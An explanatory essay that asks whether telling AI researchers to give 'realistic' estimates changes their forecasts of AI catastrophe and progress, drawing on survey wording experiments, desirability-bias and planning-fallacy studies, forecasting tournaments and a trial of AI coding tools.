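# Whether instructions to give realistic estimates change AI researchers' risk forecasts

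## What a realism instruction could change in a forecast

People who survey artificial intelligence (AI) researchers usually ask when AI will reach some level of ability and how likely it is to do great harm, including human extinction. Some of the most widely reported answers come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the 2023 round, 2,778 researchers took part, and their median probability for extinction or a comparable disaster was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Journalists and people arguing over policy cite such figures, so it matters how reliable they are.

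A realism instruction is a sentence in a questionnaire that tells respondents to give realistic estimates, with no guidance on how to do so. It is easy to add, but whether it helps is harder to tell, because "helps" could mean that it changes the forecast, brings the forecast closer to what the respondent believes, or makes the forecast more accurate. The instruction could change a forecast without bringing it closer to the respondent's beliefs, and a forecast that matches those beliefs can still be wrong.

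Searches of arXiv and the open web found no trial, as of December 2026, that randomly assigned AI researchers to receive either a realism instruction or none. The closest studies varied other parts of the question. In the 2023 ESPAI, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) gave randomly chosen groups different wordings of similar questions, but none included an instruction to be realistic. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, also used two forms of one forecasting question, one with fixed dates and one with fixed probabilities. Predictions about the effect of a realism instruction therefore have to rely on wording experiments like these, experiments on people other than AI researchers, and studies of incentives and workplaces.

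### What a stated 5% is

Taken at face value, an answer of "5%" means the researcher thinks an AI catastrophe is about as likely as drawing the one marked ball from an urn of twenty. But the answer is only a report of what the researcher believes. Park, Windschitl and colleagues, in *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, call the belief a person holds a "subjective probability" and the answer the person communicates a "likelihood judgment". Elicitation is the procedure for turning the belief into an answer, and a realism instruction is a small change to that procedure.

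We can check a weather forecaster's calibration by collecting all the days to which they gave a 5% chance of rain and seeing whether about one in twenty were wet. There is no similar set of cases for AI catastrophe. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that nobody has a track record even on the arrival of human-level AI, since it is a single event that has not yet happened, and that good calibration on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to it. Waiting to see what happens would not help much either. If one forecaster gives 5% for a catastrophe this century and another gives 10%, a century without one would favour the lower forecast by a factor of only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06.

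There is also no accepted calculation to compare the answers with. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the odds of an asteroid strike from past observations and the physics of moving bodies. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor find no comparable set of past cases for extinction by AI and no theory from which to deduce the odds, which leaves subjective judgement. Engineers who assess nuclear plants break a disaster into component failures, put a probability on each and combine the probabilities. That works when they can list the failures in advance, which Jackson, Raman and colleagues argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) is not possible for general-purpose AI systems.

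Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds of the ESPAI, accepts in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the answers are rough estimates. But she argues that every policy on AI already rests on somebody's guess about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guess of whoever has to decide. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* but chose not to ask for probabilities of catastrophe, arguing that such questions hide the diversity and uncertainty normal in science. On either view, nobody will soon be able to show directly that a realism instruction made catastrophe forecasts more accurate, so that part of the case for the instruction has to rely on evidence from questions that can be settled within months or years.

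### What "realistic" can mean to a respondent

Suppose a researcher believes, after some thought, that there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. The questionnaire then calls for a realistic estimate. What should the researcher write?

If "realistic" means an unbiased probability, the answer is 10%. Most survey designers presumably intend this meaning, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a report on a survey of machine learning researchers, uses the phrase "realistic odds" in roughly this sense.

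But people also use "realistic" for the course of events they actually expect. The researcher thinks there is a 90% chance of no catastrophe, so a researcher trying to describe the expected future could reasonably write something close to zero. *What will mobile and virtual work look like in the future?*, a study of expert opinion on working life, similarly labels scenarios "realistic" if the experts rated them probable and "unrealistic" if they rated them improbable. By that standard, a catastrophe with a 10% chance of happening is unrealistic, even though a 10% chance of losing everything would be a serious matter.

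The difference between an expected outcome and a probability matters in practice. Grace and colleagues report that 68.3% of respondents to the 2023 ESPAI thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, yet 48.4% of this group still put at least a 5% chance on extremely bad outcomes. If an instruction led these people to describe only the future they expect, their answers would leave out that chance, which is the part that matters most for policy. Conversely, people can predict an outcome that they consider unlikely. Park and colleagues cite a study of petroleum exploration in which many experts predicted that a well would succeed while putting its chance of success below 30%.

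Dates have the same ambiguity. A researcher's forecast for an AI milestone might follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of late dates, with a median of 20 years from now and a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale. The milestone would be equally likely to arrive before or after the 20-year mark, but the single most likely date would be 20/*e*, or about 7 years away. Both are honest answers to a request for a realistic date, and they differ by more than a decade.

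Another respondent may take the word as a warning against wishful thinking and try to strip out whatever hope has added. Which way the number then moves depends on what the respondent was hoping for. Yet another may hear advice that project managers often give, to allow for setbacks. For capability forecasts that advice points to later dates. For catastrophe it has no clear direction, because setbacks in building powerful AI would postpone the danger, whereas setbacks in making it safe would increase it. (Psychologists have tested requests for realistic scenarios on people planning their own work, though not on people forecasting disasters.)

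Finally, a respondent may take "realistic" to mean sensible, the sort of number a serious person gives. That respondent will look for a moderate figure, and what counts as moderate depends on what their colleagues say. A researcher who believes the risk is 10% will give a lower number if colleagues mostly say 1%, and might give a higher one if they mostly say 30%.

Survey reports present forecasts as unbiased probabilities, but respondents could take "realistic" to mean something else. The instruction doesn't specify a meaning, so some of the change it caused in forecasts could come from people answering a different question.

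### Optimism without wishing

Most of the case for a realism instruction rests on the suspicion that forecasters are too hopeful. This suspicion often confuses unrealistic optimism with desirability bias. Unrealistic optimism means forecasting better outcomes than those that occur, whatever the cause. Desirability bias is narrower and means a change in a forecast caused by wanting the outcome. *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism* (Shepperd, Klein and colleagues, 2013) identifies four types of unrealistic optimism, which correspond to different ways of measuring it.

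*Wishful Thinking about the Future* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2009) explains why an overly optimistic expectation does not establish that a wish caused it. People may underestimate their risk of a disease because nobody told them what makes a person vulnerable to it, and a gambler may expect a roulette ball to land on a desired slot because of a mistaken idea of how chance works. A correlation between what people want and what they expect is not enough either. The study of mobile work found one among its experts (*r* = 0.43 between how desirable and how probable they rated a future scenario), but what people know about a subject can shape both their hopes and their expectations, and people also come to like what they think is coming.

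Some apparent optimism may be a statistical artefact. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, ran five studies of the familiar finding that people think misfortune is more likely to happen to the average person than to themselves. They found no optimism after controlling for statistical artefacts, and in two of the studies participants overestimated the chance of severe outcomes relative to neutral ones. These results count against the assumption that people must be playing down the risk of extinction, though comparing oneself with an average person is very different from forecasting the effects of a technology.

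An instruction to be realistic can, at best, correct wishful thinking. *Belief in optimism might be more problematic than actual optimism* argues that people who blame optimism for their errors in predicting how long a task will take may never notice the real cause, which is that the length and familiarity of earlier tasks distorted their memory of them. Similarly, an AI researcher who has misjudged how quickly computing costs will fall will not correct that estimate by setting hope aside.

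### Where an instruction could act

A little bookkeeping helps to keep these influences apart. The equation below is this text's own device, with no claim to describe what goes on in anyone's head. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is a probability:

**stated log-odds = believed log-odds + wording shift + desire shift + reporting shift**

The believed log-odds represent what the respondent's own reading of the evidence supports, apart from their wishes. The wording shift comes from how the question is worded, such as whether it supplies a year or a probability. The desire shift comes from wanting or dreading the outcome. The reporting shift is the difference between the number the respondent has in mind and the number they are willing to report.

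Log-odds work well here because a given shift multiplies the odds by the same factor wherever it starts, and the resulting probability always stays between 0 and 100%. A stated probability of 5% corresponds to odds of 0.05/0.95, or 1 to 19, and log-odds of about −2.94. Doubling the odds adds ln 2, about 0.69, to the log-odds, which gives odds of 2 to 19 and a probability of 2/21, or about 9.5%. The same shift takes 1% to just under 2%, a rise of about 1 percentage point, and 50% to about 67%, a rise of about 17 points.

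There is some basis for the scale in research on judgement. *The bounded log-odds model of frequency and probability distortion* (2019) reports that when people distort probabilities, the distortion is typically a straight line in log-odds, and that experimenters can change both its slope and its intercept. The equation above allows only the intercept to move. That is a simplification, and it fits the reading of "realistic" as "moderate" badly, since a pull towards the middle raises low answers and reduces high ones. *Dissecting Bayes* gives the fuller formula:

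Lo(*p̂*) = *γ* Lo(*p*) + (1 − *γ*) Lo(*p₀*)

Here Lo means log-odds, *p̂* is the estimate, *p* is the correct probability, *p₀* is a fixed point towards which estimates drift, and *γ* is the slope. If *γ* is one half and *p₀* is 50%, the estimate is about 9% when the correct probability is 1%, and about 91% when it is 99%. A trial that measured only the average answer could miss this shift towards *p₀* entirely.

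A realism instruction's obvious target is the desire shift, provided the wish has influenced the answer recently enough for the respondent to notice and undo its effect. But a hope that has guided years of reading and choice of colleagues will have become part of what the person believes by the time of the survey, and one sentence in a questionnaire is unlikely to change that.

The instruction could also change the reporting shift in either direction. The instruction is itself wording, so it could add a wording shift, most obviously by leading people to describe the future they expect. The believed log-odds should stay the same, because the word "realistic" gives no new information about AI. The instruction might make someone think for longer, but a procedural instruction, which prescribes a step such as listing reasons for failure or looking up past cases, is more likely to change what the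 person believes.

Removing one shift does not always bring an answer closer to the belief. If a question's wording doubles the odds for the researcher with the 10% belief, while hope for a good outcome halves them, the two shifts cancel and the stated answer is 10%. An instruction that removed only the hope would push the answer up to about 18%. Each answer reveals only the sum of the four terms, so a simple trial with and without the instruction could measure how far the sum moved but could not show which term had moved.

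### Two directions of optimism

Optimism about AI can mean expecting rapid progress or expecting little harm. If wishful thinking affects both forecasts, removing it would lead researchers to expect capabilities to arrive later and risks to be higher.

However, many researchers do not wish for faster progress. Grace and colleagues asked which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future. Of the respondents, 38.4% chose faster progress, 34.7% chose slower progress, and 26.9% chose the current speed. A researcher may want their own project to succeed quickly while thinking the world would be better off if the field moved more slowly, and the question did not cover this. Still, if these answers are a fair guide to what researchers want, removing the influence of those wishes from capability forecasts would move some dates later and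 others earlier, perhaps with little change in the median.

It is much safer to assume that researchers share the same wishes about harm, since hardly anyone wants a catastrophe. AI researchers also tend to think well of the technology. In a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 87% of them said that its benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and only 3% named existential risk as their biggest concern. These opinions don't measure bias, but they suggest that if desire shifts risk forecasts at all, it mostly lowers them.

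The two corrections can work against each other within a single answer. Assume for simplicity that an AI catastrophe requires high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that outperform humans at every task. The probability of catastrophe this century is then the probability that HLMI arrives this century times the probability of catastrophe if it does. A hopeful researcher might put these at 80% and 10%, for an overall risk of 8%. After trying to be realistic, the same researcher might say 60% and 12%, which lowers the overall risk to 7.2% even though the conditional risk is higher. If the conditional risk had risen to 15% instead, the overall risk would have been 9%. So the effect of a realism instruction could depend on whether respondents are asked about risk within a time limit or asked to assume that HLMI will exist.

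Researchers may also adjust their forecasts depending on what they are willing to be seen saying. High probabilities of extinction have become associated with one side of a public dispute. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he had declined to take the ESPAI after reading its questions, many of which he thought came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. A researcher whose colleagues share that opinion may well take "give a realistic estimate" as a hint to keep the number low.

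In a comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a respondent to a 2020 survey of researchers in AI alignment and long-term strategy described feeling uneasy about giving 65% to outcomes that respected colleagues would probably put at 10%, for fear of making the community look weird. The respondent gave their true estimates anyway, and thought the survey had been anonymous. But in two conversations with people who seemed likely to be put off by high numbers, the respondent had noticed giving unusually low probabilities for the arrival of transformative AI. This is one person's recollection, so it cannot show how common such shading is, but it is some evidence that the reporting shift happens.

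A realism instruction could have two opposing effects on a respondent whose hope lowers their forecast. Suppose they believe the risk is 10%, but hope halves their stated answer to about 5%. The instruction prompts them to set the hope aside, which restores the 10%. But it also leads them to think that sensible people give smaller numbers, so they halve their answer again. They answer 5% with or without the instruction, but for different reasons.

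## Whether wishes change stated probabilities

An instruction to be realistic can correct wishful thinking only if wishes have changed the estimate. Everyday evidence suggests that they do. Before the 1932 American presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, while 73% of Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. Krizan and Windschitl, in their 2007 review, *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, do not count such figures as proof of wishful thinking, because a correlation cannot show that the wish caused the forecast. Testing that requires an experiment that randomly assigns which outcome each person wants.

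The outcome must also be outside the participants' control. A runner who badly wants to win trains harder, so wanting to win can be a good reason to expect it. The same applies to AI researchers to a small degree, since their work may affect how things turn out. Not every influence of their wishes on their forecasts is therefore an error.

### The marked-card task

Experimenters usually make people want a particular outcome by using a card game that the psychologist R. W. Marks used with children in 1951. Marks told each child what share of a pack were picture cards, from 10% to 90%. She then said that drawing a picture would win the child a point or, with another pack, lose one. Before each draw, she asked whether the child expected a picture, requesting "what you really believe will happen". Both packs had the same proportion of pictures, so only the point at stake gave the children a reason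 to answer differently. Yet when one card in ten was a picture, almost half of the children expected to draw one if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them one.

Marks's question included something close to a realism instruction, but the children's answers still followed their wishes. No group of children heard the question without that phrase, so it may still have weakened the effect. Wishes had less effect on undergraduates when Irwin ran the task in 1953. In that study, 61% expected a marked card when it would win them points, compared with 48% when it would lose them points.

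Krizan and Windschitl pooled experiments of this kind and found that the effect depends on the type of question. For yes-or-no predictions in games of chance, twelve samples with 841 adults gave an odds ratio of 2.26 (95% confidence interval 1.89 to 2.71). At that ratio, if half the participants would predict a card when they don't want it, about 69% would predict it when they do. For judgements of probability or confidence in such games, nine samples with 286 people showed that wanting an outcome raised the average answer by 0.01 standard deviations (−0.10 to 0.12).

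Surveys of AI researchers mostly ask for probabilities, but this null result may not apply to them. A person who knows that four cards in ten are marked can simply answer 40%, and no such figure is available for AI. Contests and markets are a better comparison because people have to work out the odds for themselves. The review has only five such samples, with 409 people in total. The effect across them is small, at 0.20 (0.08 to 0.31), and varies widely between samples. In two experiments by Price, people in newly formed dart-throwing teams rated their own side's chance of winning 3 to 10 percentage points higher than their opponents did. In a trivia contest, however, people were too optimistic about a teammate's chances in easy categories and too pessimistic in hard ones, which looks less like wishing than like forgetting that the opponent faces the same questions.

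The review also compared experiments that stressed accuracy, through instructions, payments or both, with experiments that did not. For yes-or-no predictions, the odds ratio was 2.09 when accuracy was stressed and 2.31 when it was not. The difference was not statistically significant, but with five samples in one group and seven in the other, the comparison could easily have missed a useful effect of stressing accuracy.

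### Biased guessing

Wishes can change people's predictions without changing the probabilities they state. If wanting a card made a four-in-ten chance look larger, probability judgements should rise too. People might instead see the odds correctly but demand less evidence before predicting something pleasant. In *The desirability bias in predictions*, Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010) proposed another explanation, which they call biased guessing. People assess the odds realistically, but when a prediction feels arbitrary, as it does with five cards of each kind, they guess the outcome they want.

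They tested the idea in five experiments with undergraduates, starting with a stricter version of the card task. Each of 15 participants faced 30 decks of ten cards, with two kinds of marking in each deck. A screen that the experimenter could not see showed whether one of the markings would win the participant $1, lose them $1 or do nothing. The experimenter then announced how many cards carried each marking, and the participant predicted which would come up, earning 25 cents for each correct answer. Nobody learned any results until after all 30 rounds. Because the experimenter did not know which marking the participant wanted, the experimenter's tone of voice could not hint at it.

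The later experiments varied this design. Experiment 2 gave some participants trivia questions instead of cards, such as whether a blue whale or a lion makes the louder noise, and a dollar depended on which answer was correct. Experiment 3 added questions so hard that participants could only guess, such as whether Paris got its first police force in 1676 or 1667. Experiment 4 returned to cards and gave some participants a sliding scale of likelihood instead of two buttons. Experiment 5 asked everyone to rate each card draw twice, once as a statistical assessment and once as a hunch.

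The table shows how often participants predicted the given marking or answer. The rows for scales instead show the average rating they gave it, from 0 to 100%.

| Experiment and type of answer | Wanted | Neutral | Unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: cards, prediction | 68.7% | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| 2: cards, prediction | 66.7% | 54.0% | 40.7% |
| 2: trivia, prediction | 57.9% | 54.0% | 52.3% |
| 3: ordinary trivia, prediction | 61.7% | 53.3% | 52.8% |
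| 3: near-impossible trivia, prediction | 48.3% | 42.5% | 30.8% |
| 4: cards, prediction | 72.3% | 48.2% | 37.7% |
| 4: cards, likelihood scale | 52.8% | 50.2% | 47.8% |
| 5: cards, assessment scale | 50.5% | 50.2% | 49.7% |
| 5: cards, hunch scale | 57.3% | 50.3% | 49.1% |

The gap between wanted and unwanted outcomes was 26 to 35 percentage points with cards, but 9 points or less, and not significant, with ordinary trivia questions. This fits poorly with the idea that wishes distort the evidence, since half-remembered facts should be easier to distort than a count of cards. The effect was significant again with near-impossible questions, as expected if wishes bias guesses, although the difference between these and the ordinary questions was not itself significant.

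In experiment 4, the gap on the likelihood scale was only 5 points, at the edge of significance. Participants rated an unwanted card 47.8% likely and a neutral one 50.2%, a shift of about −0.1 in log-odds. The same shift would turn a 10% estimate of catastrophe into 9.2%, a much smaller change than the difference between medians of 5% and 10% under different wordings in the 2023 ESPAI. However, participants stood to lose only a dollar, and the effect might be larger when people stand to lose everything.

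Experiment 5 comes closest to testing a realism instruction. It asked participants for assessments from a "rational, statistical, and objective" point of view, and their wishes did not affect those ratings. Wishes did raise participants' hunches, but only about cards they wanted. Hunches about unwanted cards, which are the closer parallel to a catastrophe, did not differ reliably from hunches about neutral ones. The experiment also does not show that the wording kept the assessments unbiased, because participants could tell the right answer from the deck and all of them received the same instructions.

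Park and colleagues moved to real contests, where nobody supplies the odds. In one study, 269 students watched a video of a close basketball game. A coin toss had assigned each student a team to support, and they would get a candy bar if it won. The video stopped with ten seconds left, and the students either predicted the winner or judged which team was more likely to win. The two questions are logically equivalent and offered the same two answers, but 75.4% of the students making a prediction picked their own team, compared with 48.9% of those judging likelihood.

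If the difference persists when both groups have two options, the original account is wrong to attribute it to the response scale. Park and colleagues argue that people tend to give a hunch when asked for a prediction but assess the evidence when asked about likelihood. In a separate study, people saw the prediction question as more of a request for a hunch than the likelihood question, though the difference was modest (3.34 against 2.88 on a five-point scale).

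People's wishes sometimes affected their answers to likelihood questions too. In another study, 314 students followed an endurance race between two athletes, and each student was randomly assigned one of them. Among students asked to predict the winner, 82.4% picked their own athlete. So did 67.6% of those asked which athlete was more likely to win, and 64.7% of those who answered that question on a six-point scale. Without bias, all three figures would have been near 50%. The gap between predictions and likelihood judgements came entirely from students whose athlete was in second place. Among these students, 82.3% of those making predictions picked their own athlete, but only 44.2% of those judging likelihood did.

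Windschitl, Miller and colleagues, in *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, also found the bias in predictions about toy-car races, and it was larger when the cars looked evenly matched. Obstacles that made the races depend more on luck did not reliably increase the bias, although the researchers had expected them to because of biased guessing.

An instruction to give realistic estimates could therefore increase the bias that survey designers hoped to remove. If respondents take "realistic" to mean the future they actually expect, they make a prediction instead of judging a likelihood, and wishes have the most influence on predictions.

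### The search for a motivational bias

Harris and colleagues attribute much apparent optimism to statistical artefacts and explain how one of them arises. Suppose that 6% of people will get lung cancer and that everyone already knows whether they will. A survey asks them to compare their risk with the average person's on a scale from −3 to +3. The 6% who will get cancer circle +3, and the other 94%, whose risk is a little below average, circle −1. The mean answer is 0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76. Researchers would ordinarily interpret that as optimism, although everyone answered correctly. Because the scale stops at +3, the few high-risk answers can't offset all the others. Small samples add to the problem because they often include too few high-risk people.

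By the same arithmetic, people should look pessimistic about rare good events. Harris and colleagues found this among 102 students, who on average rated themselves less likely than their peers to have good fortune, such as a very high starting salary, and also less likely to suffer misfortune. How common the students thought an event was explained 58% of the variation in the ratings, and how desirable they found it explained no additional variation.

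In other experiments, the same team avoided the problem by giving everyone the same information. Students looked at a grid of hospital beds, some infected with a deadly virus, and estimated the chance that a patient would end up in an infected one. Those who imagined themselves as the patient did not give lower estimates than those who imagined a student called Sarah as the patient.

In a further experiment, the researchers put six counters in a bag, one of them red, and asked participants for the chance of drawing the red one at least once in four draws, with the counter replaced after each draw. The average answer was 37.2% when nothing depended on the draw and 45.7% when drawing red meant losing £5. The threat of a loss raised the estimate, the opposite of wishful thinking. The correct answer is 1 − (5/6)⁴, or about 51.8%, so the answers under threat were also more accurate, though presumably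 by luck. A follow-up that took more care to convince participants that the money was theirs did not find the same overall rise.

People might overstate a danger because underestimating it usually does more harm than overestimating it, an assumption that Park and colleagues report finding in several studies of pessimistic forecasts. If AI researchers overstate risk for this reason, an effective instruction to be realistic would lower their estimates of the probability of catastrophe.

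These results conflict with the card experiments less than they seem to, because Harris and colleagues asked for comparisons and probabilities, whereas wishes have shown a strong effect mainly in yes-or-no predictions.

### AI forecasts that came due

These experiments used forecasts about cards, games and diseases. Forecasts about AI whose outcomes are now known provide a rougher but more direct test. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 169 people, including specialists in subjects such as AI and climate change and "superforecasters" who had forecast accurately before. It rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had been resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

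Both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that specialists had given this outcome a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Specialists had given 21.4%, and superforecasters 9.3%, to the score that models achieved on MATH, a test of competition problems. Across these two outcomes and the scores on two other tests, MMLU and QuALITY, specialists had given an average of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%. A single misjudgement about language models could explain all four underestimates, so they are weaker evidence than four separate surprises would be.

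Forecasters in the same tournament made the opposite error about climate technology. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median specialist 0.60 million. Both errors are consistent with wishful thinking, since people who join a tournament about threats to humanity may well hope for slow AI and fast carbon capture. They don't establish that wishes were the cause, because nobody assigned the forecasters those hopes, and a forecaster without them could have misjudged two unfamiliar technologies in the same way.

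People overestimated the benefits of AI coding tools in a trial by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The trial recruited 16 developers, who supplied 246 tasks from software projects they knew well. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use it. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Economists and machine learning experts who read a description of the trial expected cuts of 39% and 38%, even though the researchers offered to pay them for accuracy. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers still believed afterward that it had cut their time by 20%.

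The developers may have wanted the tools to work, but forecasters also had good evidence that AI would save time. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, had measured a time saving of about 21% among 96 Google engineers, and Becker and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a simple programming exercise that found 56%. Someone with no feelings about AI could have averaged the two and got 38.5%, almost exactly what the outside experts predicted.

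METR (2026), the organisation behind the trial, began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers took about 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new recruits took about 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they did not want to do without it. The developers' forecast of a 24% saving was wrong for the tools of early 2025, but it may not have been far off a year later.

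The tournament's forecasters expected too little of AI, while the developers and outside experts in the coding trial expected too much. Part of the reason may be that test scores and hours saved on a mature software project measure different things. A general reminder not to get carried away about AI would have made forecasts more accurate in the coding trial but less accurate in the tournament. A superforecaster who responded by halving the odds would have lowered the 2.3% for a mathematics gold medal to 1.2%.

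Neither case shows that wishes bias estimates of catastrophe. Nobody varied what the forecasters wanted, and the questions were about what AI can do or how much time it saves, not about harm. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the settled questions and beliefs about long-term risks, so there is no sign that forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities also underestimated its dangers.

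The evidence is also too weak to rule out a larger effect on AI researchers' forecasts, however. Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people restrain their wishful thinking when they know that somebody can check the answer. In the laboratory, people soon learned whether each card was marked, and the tournament's early questions had answers within a few years. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction this century at 5% faces no such check, so wishes may influence that estimate more than they influenced the estimates in any of these studies.

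## What happens when people are told to be realistic or told what to consider

An obvious way to correct overly hopeful forecasts is to ask for realistic ones. Psychologists have tested similar instructions, mostly on people predicting events in their own lives, as well as procedural ones, such as asking people to list reasons why a plan could fail. Several of these studies compared the forecasts with what happened later, so they can show both whether an instruction changed the forecasts and whether it made them more accurate.

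### Realistic and best-case plans

Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000), in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, studied how students predict when they will finish their work. In Experiment 1, 78 students each chose an assignment due within three weeks and described how they would complete it. The researchers randomly assigned them to write a best-case scenario, a worst-case scenario or what the paper calls a realistic one. Each student then gave the date they would finish if the scenario came true, followed by a final prediction of when they would actually finish. A few days after the deadline, the researchers phoned the students to ask when they had finished.

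The table shows the averages. Times are in days before the deadline, so a negative number means late.

| Measure | Realistic | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism of the scenario (raters' scores, 1 to 10) | 7.36 | 8.47 | 2.65 |
| Problems mentioned in the scenario | 0.48 | 0.13 | 5.85 |
| Finish if the scenario came true | 1.43 | 2.37 | −0.74 |
| Final prediction | 1.06 | 1.51 | 1.37 |
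| Actual finish | 0.32 | −0.50 | 0.11 |

The final predictions did not differ significantly between the groups, and all three groups were too optimistic. Overall, students expected to finish 1.35 days before the deadline but finished 0.01 days before it. None predicted a late finish, but 20% finished late.

The researchers asked students in the "realistic" group only to describe "a future scenario of how the assignment will be completed", which is an ordinary planning question. They never told these students to set hope aside or allow for setbacks. The students' answers are therefore better evidence of how people plan without a realism instruction than of how they plan with one, although a popular retelling of the experiment takes it to show that people give the same forecast whether you ask for a realistic one or a best-case one.

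Raters who did not know which instructions each student had received judged the best-case scenarios to be more optimistic than the realistic ones. The finishing dates in the best-case scenarios were almost a day earlier on average, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The experiment had only about 26 students in each group, so it could also have missed a modest effect on the final predictions. The realistic group expected to finish 0.45 days closer to the deadline than the best-case group. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, a rough 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from 1.4 days closer to the deadline to half a day further from it. The students' average error was 1.34 days, so the experiment can't rule out an effect as large as the entire error.

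Newby-Clark and colleagues doubt that low statistical power explains the result, because two of their later experiments found effects with similar numbers of people. However, those effects were at least twice as large relative to the spread of answers. Detecting a difference as small as the one between the realistic and best-case groups would usually take more than 200 people per group.

### Setbacks that people imagine and then ignore

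The later experiments used stronger prompts to make people consider setbacks. In Experiment 2, 107 students wrote a plan for an assignment, then a second plan supposing that the first had not worked out, and then a third supposing that neither had. The later plans contained more problems, but the students' final predictions followed the first plan. The 92 students whose finishing times the researchers could obtain predicted, on average, that they would finish 1.79 days before the deadline, but they finished 0.98 days before it. Predictions based on the dates in their second or third plans would have been less biased.

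Experiment 3 tested whether the order of the scenarios mattered. Some students wrote a best-case scenario and then a worst-case one, others wrote them in the opposite order, and a control group wrote none. The groups' final predictions did not differ significantly, and each group finished about a day later than it had predicted. The students who wrote scenarios were also asked to predict "as accurately as possible", but they were still too optimistic.

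Experiment 4 tested whether the students had ignored the worst cases because they were far-fetched. The researchers asked 98 students to write a plausible or implausible story in which they filed their tax returns either on 2 April (optimistic) or on the deadline, 30 April (pessimistic). The students then predicted when they would actually file. Those who wrote a plausible optimistic story expected to file 19.5 days early, compared with 11.9 days for an implausible one. After pessimistic stories, plausibility made no significant difference (14.0 and 15.8 days).

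The students therefore gave some weight to whether a hopeful story was believable, but a believable story about delay made them no more cautious than an unbelievable one. Newby-Clark and colleagues suspected that people dismiss setbacks in their own plans because they want the plans to succeed. If so, people with nothing at stake should take the same setbacks seriously.

### Forecasts for someone else

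In Experiment 5, 98 other students each read one of the tax stories and predicted when its author had actually filed. They also saw the author's instructions, so they knew that the researchers had asked for an optimistic or pessimistic story. Even so, readers of optimistic stories predicted that the author had filed 21.6 days early, while readers of pessimistic stories predicted 6.4 days early.

This fits the idea that people disregard setbacks because of what they want, but authors and readers differed in more than their wishes. Authors also knew their own habits and commitments, while readers knew little beyond the story.

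Using the pessimistic stories did not make readers accurate either. Among authors with known filing dates, those with optimistic stories filed 10.9 days early, but their readers predicted 20.4 days early. Those with pessimistic stories filed 13.4 days early, but their readers predicted 6.1. Readers showed no overall bias only because these errors largely cancelled out.

In another study, observers were too pessimistic. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, gave students one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour. Students who received no special instruction expected to finish after 5.5 days and took 6.8. Observers who read about these students predicted 8.5 days. The average error, ignoring its direction, was 2.7 days for the observers and 1.8 for the students themselves, but the difference was not significant.

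The observers did think about the task differently. When they wrote down their thoughts, 48% mentioned the student's past record, compared with 2.4% of the students themselves. Observers were also about four times as likely to mention possible problems.

AI researchers can be in either position. They are like students predicting their own work when they forecast when their team will finish training a model, but more like observers when they answer a survey about the whole field or about a catastrophe that somebody else's system might cause. Even then, their careers may depend on how AI develops. These studies give little reason to expect observers' forecasts to be more accurate, but they suggest that those forecasts may be easier to change. Asking researchers in a survey to imagine a catastrophe before estimating its probability might raise their estimates even without new evidence.

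### Realistic answers near the best case

Sjåstad and Van Bavel (2023), in *The Best-Case Heuristic*, came closer to testing a realism instruction. In four experiments, 2,900 Americans made predictions about their health during the COVID-19 pandemic, their romantic relationships and a presidential election. Each prediction was for the scenario they considered most realistic, the best case or the worst case. The realistic predictions were much closer to the best-case ones than to the worst-case ones. In the fourth experiment, where each person answered for only one scenario, the realistic and best-case predictions were practically identical.

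People may therefore stay hopeful even when a question asks for realism. But an answer near the best case is not necessarily too optimistic. Suppose a couple has a 90% chance of still being together in a year and rating their relationship 9 out of 10, and a 10% chance of having separated, which counts as 0. Somebody who knew these odds would correctly give 9, the best case, as the most likely outcome and 8.1 as the average.

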